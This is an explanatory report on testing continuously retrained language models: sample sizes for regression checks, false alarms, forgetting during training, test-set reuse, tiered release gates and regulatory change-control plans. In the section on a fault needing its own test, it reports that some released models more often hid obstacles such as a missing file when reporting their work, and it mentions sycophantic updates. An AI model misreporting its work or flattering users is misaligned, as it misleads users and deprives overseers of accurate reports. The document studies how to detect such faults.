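OpenAI approved its April 2025 update partly because none of its tests measured sycophancy. A test that is too small can miss a fault even if it measures the right thing, and a developer who releases a version every few hours has little time to run a large one. Cursor, for example, has to fit data collection, training and Composer's evaluation suites into a five-hour cycle.

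### How many items a small drop requires

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so its accuracy on the whole pool could easily be anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%.

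To compare two versions, a developer can work out in advance how many questions the test needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² V / δ².

Here δ is the drop the developer wants to detect, and V is the variance, for a single question, of the difference between the two versions' scores. The usual values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If each version answers its own random set of questions at about 80% accuracy, V is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Detecting a drop of half a point then takes

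7.85 × 0.32 / 0.005² ≈ 100,000 questions per version.

Much of this noise arises because one version happens to get harder questions than the other. In a *paired* comparison, both versions answer the same questions, and V is roughly the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. Successive checkpoints are nearly the same model, so this share can be small. If it is 4%, the developer needs only about 12,600 questions.

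*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired results that are either right or wrong. The test ignores questions whose result stayed the same. If b questions are newly wrong and c are newly right, the test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), and a value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. On 10,000 questions, 225 new errors and 175 new successes give 2.5, a significant drop. On 1,000 questions, 23 new errors and 17 new successes give 0.95, which could easily be chance.

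Language models add a further source of noise because they usually sample their answers, so the same checkpoint can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Miller's formula for V separates the two sources. If each version gives K answers per question,

V = ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K,

where ω² measures how much the versions truly differ from question to question, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the randomness of their answers. Suppose ω² is 0.001 and each σ² is 0.05. One answer per question gives V = 0.101, and ten answers reduce it to 0.011.

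| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a 0.5-point drop | Smallest drop that 1,000 questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 100,000 | 5.0 points |
| Same questions, 4% with different results | 12,600 | 1.8 points |
| Same questions, 10% with different results because of sampling | 31,700 | 2.8 points |
| The same, with ten answers per question | 3,500 | 0.9 points |

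Using ten answers per question reduces the number of test questions someone has to write and check. It doesn't save computing time, since 3,500 questions then need 35,000 answers.

These figures assume the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives, so a test like that needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. A coding suite with dozens of tasks from one codebase probably has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

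Agents also take a long time to test. The median task in Beam's training took about 12 minutes, so one machine could finish about five an hour. At that rate, finishing 12,600 tasks in an hour would take about 2,500 machines. A one-hour limit would also cut off the longest tasks, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

A quick gate can therefore detect a drop of two or three points, or a major fault such as broken tool calls, but not a drop of half a point. It is even worse at catching rare failures. If a version completes 1,000 test sessions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

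### False alarms and slow losses

A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If the developer tests one metric on each release for a drop at the 5% level, the test will raise about 1.7 false alarms a week even if nothing gets worse. With 20 independent metrics, there would be about 34 false alarms a week, or one per release on average. Staff who see that many will soon ignore them.

When running many tests, statisticians usually require stronger evidence from each one. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that a third of the gaps between neighboring models in one public ranking were not significant after such a correction. To allow only one false alarm a week across 20 metrics, a developer would have to test each metric at about the 0.15% level. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real drop would then take more than twice as many questions.

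Retesting on new questions whenever an alarm goes off takes less work. Two tests at the 5% level both raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, or about once in 12 weeks for a single metric. However, requiring both tests to agree misses more real drops. If each test detects a certain drop 80% of the time, both detect it only 64% of the time.

A series of small losses is harder to detect. Suppose each release lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. A paired test on 1,000 questions, with 4% of results changing, would raise an alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if accuracy were unchanged. Over 20 releases, or just over four days, accuracy would fall by 4 points, but the developer would see roughly two alarms instead of one and have no reason to worry.

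To solve this, the developer can compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with the previous checkpoint. After 20 releases, perhaps 12% of the results would differ from the older version's, so the standard error would be 1.1 points. A test on the same 1,000 questions would then detect the 4-point loss about 98% of the time. The developer should change the fixed version rarely, and only after fully testing its replacement. Otherwise, later comparisons would miss any losses that occurred before the change.

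A release rule that requires "no significant regression" is easiest to pass with a small test, because small tests rarely find significant differences. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that any drop is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is half a percentage point and 4% of results change between versions, a new version with the same overall accuracy would need about 9,900 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

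*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind and checks its testing method by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A developer can run the same check by repeatedly submitting the current checkpoint to the gate as if it were new. If a gate meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time rejects the checkpoint 20% of the time, its error bars are too narrow.

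### New errors behind a steady average

Even a precise average can hide new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied *negative flips*, items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. If those images were split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without changing the average. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one produced negative flips on 3% of images.

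A user who has built a routine around something the model did reliably will notice when it stops working, and won't care that the model has improved at someone else's task. A paired test already has the data needed to count these negative flips, but some of them are only noise. In the sampling example above, if the same checkpoint were run twice, about 5% of questions would be newly wrong in the second run.

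Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for luck in multiple-choice tests. They assume that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among k options. The share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is then

(1 − a_old)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_new),

where a is the accuracy of each version. With four options and 80% accuracy for both, this is 1.3%, so if 5% of questions are newly wrong, about 3.7% reflect a real change.

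Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after further training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but it was often worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while math and logic improved. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have seen mostly progress. The researchers caution that a newly wrong answer doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a different prompt may still produce it.

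Training can reduce negative flips directly. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would be less likely to copy its mistakes. When they retrained the same network from scratch, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

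### Does on-policy training forget less?

One argument for Cursor's approach is that on-policy training may damage old abilities less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions and tool use. They trained some versions to imitate fixed examples and others using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained by imitation lost much more.

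Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This shift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

On-policy training tends to keep this distance small. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning removes C and keeps A and B in their original proportions, so the model answers A 75% of the time and B 25%. The new model's KL divergence from the original is 0.22. If the model instead imitates a textbook that always gives B, the divergence is 1.61, although both models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that with right-or-wrong rewards and under some simplifying conditions, policy gradient training ends at the correct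 policy closest to the starting one.

Experiments tested on-policy data and learning from mistakes separately to find out which one reduced forgetting. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as imitation. A model can also stay close to the original without on-policy data. In the image experiment, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the examples came from the correct policy nearest to the original.

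Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found no such advantage when small models learned from a larger teacher. Forgetting depended much more on the learning rate than on whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At the lower rate, scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at a rate five times higher they fell by 11 to 14 points.

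The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, the student learned to match the same teacher whoever wrote the text, so both kinds of data led toward similar behavior. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the imitation examples led the model to different solutions from the ones it would have found itself. This suggests that, in a live loop, keeping updates small matters at least as much as using fresh data.

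Neither experiment involved hundreds of successive releases, and a model trained on-policy can also lose abilities it gained earlier in the same training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's success rate on each problem during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. It recorded the highest rate reached so far on each problem and how far the current rate had fallen below it. For an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, the average gain from the start of training to each problem's peak was 28.2 points, but 17.5 of those points were lost by the end, so the overall score rose by only 10.7.

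Shen and colleagues blame the changing training data. GRPO learns only from problems where the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and that set changes as the model does. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh models to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled. In one programming test, the model trained in the original order fell 12.4 points from its best performance, while the one trained on shuffled answers fell 4.3.

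A developer can mix old answers into training, though not future ones. Shen and colleagues stored correct answers and added a small imitation loss on them to each update, favoring problems the model seldom solved. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut forgetting from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. It reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. Because the old answers are used only in the imitation loss, the policy gradient still uses only current data.

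In a live product, the stored successes would be sessions that users liked. Training on them again could also preserve flattery, or habits that suited last year's software, so the developer would have to remove examples whose reward turned out to be wrong.

### Wearing out a test set

A developer with 34 releases a week would use the same test almost 1,800 times a year. The model can overfit to the test even if it never trains on the questions, because people use the scores to decide which rewards, data and checkpoints to keep. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good candidates on 1,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.63 points for each comparison. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 1.6 points better than it really is.

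Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution in *The Reusable Holdout*. The developer keeps one data set for everyday work and a second that nobody can inspect. A program compares each checkpoint's scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it reports only the everyday score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden set becomes less reliable mainly when the program reports a disagreement, so it can remain valid through a very large number of checks.

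A release gate can apply the principle by showing the training team only whether a checkpoint passed. This makes faults harder to diagnose, so the team also needs a separate set of questions that it can examine freely. VACE is a system that tests changes to an agent's tools and instructions before further training. Zhang and colleagues note that its developers acknowledge the problem of reusing validation data. The problem becomes more serious when AI systems propose the changes, because they can make many more attempts than a human team.

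A live product has the advantage of a constant supply of new test tasks. The developer can reserve some users' sessions for testing, never train on them, and use them to replace part of the test set every week. Scores from different weeks are not comparable if the tasks have changed, so the developer also has to run the fixed older version on the new tasks.

### A fault that needed its own test

Larger samples don't help if the test covers the wrong behavior. In OpenAI's November 2026 release, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released the models and added instructions in Codex that substantially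 reduce these omissions.

A coding benchmark would probably have missed this regression, since it checks the finished program, not whether the model was honest about what it couldn't finish. Users could even rate the dishonest reports higher, as simulated users did when they couldn't see that a booking had failed. OpenAI found the regression because it had built tests in which the model meets an obstacle and then has to report on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception".

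It takes many tests this specific to cover the faults that matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to bypass safeguards, health advice, hallucination, obedience to restrictions, deception about code, a broken search tool and evasion of monitoring, among other things. Two outside organizations also tested the model's alignment. Some of these tests are automatic and could run overnight, but outside testers can't examine a new model every five hours.

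### A gate with several tiers

The practical answer is to run different tests at different intervals. The following arrangement would suit a coding agent with a five-hour cycle.

| Tier | When | Contents | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Every checkpoint | About 1,000 paired tasks, scored against the previous version and a fixed one; invalid tool calls; edits and questions per session | Broken formats, drops of two points or more, slow drift |
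| Limited rollout | Every checkpoint that passes | A small share of users, with automatic alarms | Crashes and sudden changes in behavior |
| Full suite | One candidate a week | Many thousands of tasks; tests of safety, honesty and flattery; hands-on testing | Small losses and faults in particular situations |
| A/B test | Candidates that pass the full suite | At least several days of normal use | Changes in how people use the product |

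Logs from live use are especially useful for measuring simple behaviors because they are much larger than any test suite. With 30,000 sessions in a cycle, the standard error of an 80% editing rate is 0.23 percentage points. Composer's gradual shift toward asking clarifying questions would have shown up within days in a comparison with a fixed older version.

Judging user satisfaction takes longer. Suppose 10% of sessions end in a complaint. Detecting a rise to 11% takes about 15,000 sessions per version, which could fit into a few cycles. Detecting a rise to 10.3%, a change about the size of the improvement Cursor reported for Composer, takes about 160,000 per version. At 30,000 sessions per cycle, this would take more than two days even if the test used every session. Meta's seven-day tests also cover both weekdays and weekends, which a five-hour test can't.

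LMSYS describes how Miles can send a copy of each checkpoint to separate machines for evaluation while training continues. Miles attaches the results to the checkpoint that produced them and reports how many updates late they arrived. If an evaluation crashes, Miles skips it instead of stopping the training run. That is sensible for an experiment, but a release gate should treat a missing result as a failure. Otherwise, a checkpoint could reach users because its test crashed.

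Rolling back is harder when test results arrive late. If a full suite takes 20 hours, four newer checkpoints will exist by the time it finds a fault, all descended from the faulty one. To return to a checkpoint from before the fault, the developer needs the old weights and records of the training software's state and the reward rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Mao and colleagues that keeps such records for changes to an agent's components. It accepts a change only after a paired test, and it stores the evidence and the information needed to reverse the change.

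Limited rollout also conflicts with the need for on-policy data. If only 5% of users have the newest checkpoint, a batch of the same size takes 20 times as long to collect. 5% of Tab's users would still produce more than a million requests in a normal cycle, but Composer needs large batches of much longer sessions.

One compromise is to run two release channels. Volunteers would use the newest checkpoint and supply the training data, while everyone else would get a version that had passed the full test suite that week. Training could then move faster than releases to most users. The volunteers would probably be more experienced than average, though, so the model could adapt to their tastes, and the weekly A/B test would have to check whether other users liked the result. Collecting enough data from this smaller group would also take longer, so methods that tolerate older data, such as OAPL,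 would help.

### The case for speed

Small, frequent releases do make faults easier to trace. A new fault has fewer possible causes in a model that has changed once since yesterday than in one with a month of changes to its data, rewards and memory. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, and OpenAI couldn't say in its explanation how much each had contributed to the problem.

Frequent checkpoints also let the developer search for the release that introduced a fault. If Monday's version is good and the following Monday's is bad, the developer can test the version in the middle, then keep halving the range that contains the change. With 34 releases, this takes at most six tests. If an alarm goes off within one cycle, users have had the bad version for hours instead of weeks.

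These benefits depend on detecting faults. Searching for the first bad version works when a fault appears suddenly and a test can tell good versions from bad ones. If each release makes the model slightly more flattering, there is no first bad version to find, and someone has to decide how much flattery is too much.

The comparison with ordinary software is also imperfect. A programmer can often tell what a small change to a program will do by reading it. Even one update to Composer changes all its weights, and nobody can predict the effects by reading them. People can instead inspect the batch of sessions and the reward rule behind the update. Frequent updates therefore make faults easier to trace only if the developer keeps these records and changes one thing at a time.

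### Rules that require a plan in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem. A manufacturer of AI software for reading scans may want to retrain it regularly, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new review. In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

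Such a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part includes the data, the retraining method and the performance a new version must reach. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

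The EU AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in some regulated products. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must be reassessed against the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For these systems, Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loop.

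The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, while for many high-risk systems under the EU Act, the provider does the assessment itself. The EU rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so when the two articles bind providers depends on that amendment.

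A code editor isn't a medical device and would not normally be high-risk under the EU Act. It would also be hard to write an acceptable plan for a loop like Composer's. "The model will do more of what users like" is a goal that doesn't describe a change, and nobody at Cursor would have listed broken tool calls among the planned modifications. It would be easier to write a plan for a narrow change, such as adjusting how confident Tab must be before it shows a suggestion.

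Developers outside these rules can still adopt the part about testing. Before training starts, they can write down which behaviors must not change, how large a drop in performance from a fixed version they will accept, and who can stop a release. If OpenAI had decided in advance what to do if its expert testers objected to an update, it would not have had to weigh their concerns against a favorable A/B test just before launch.
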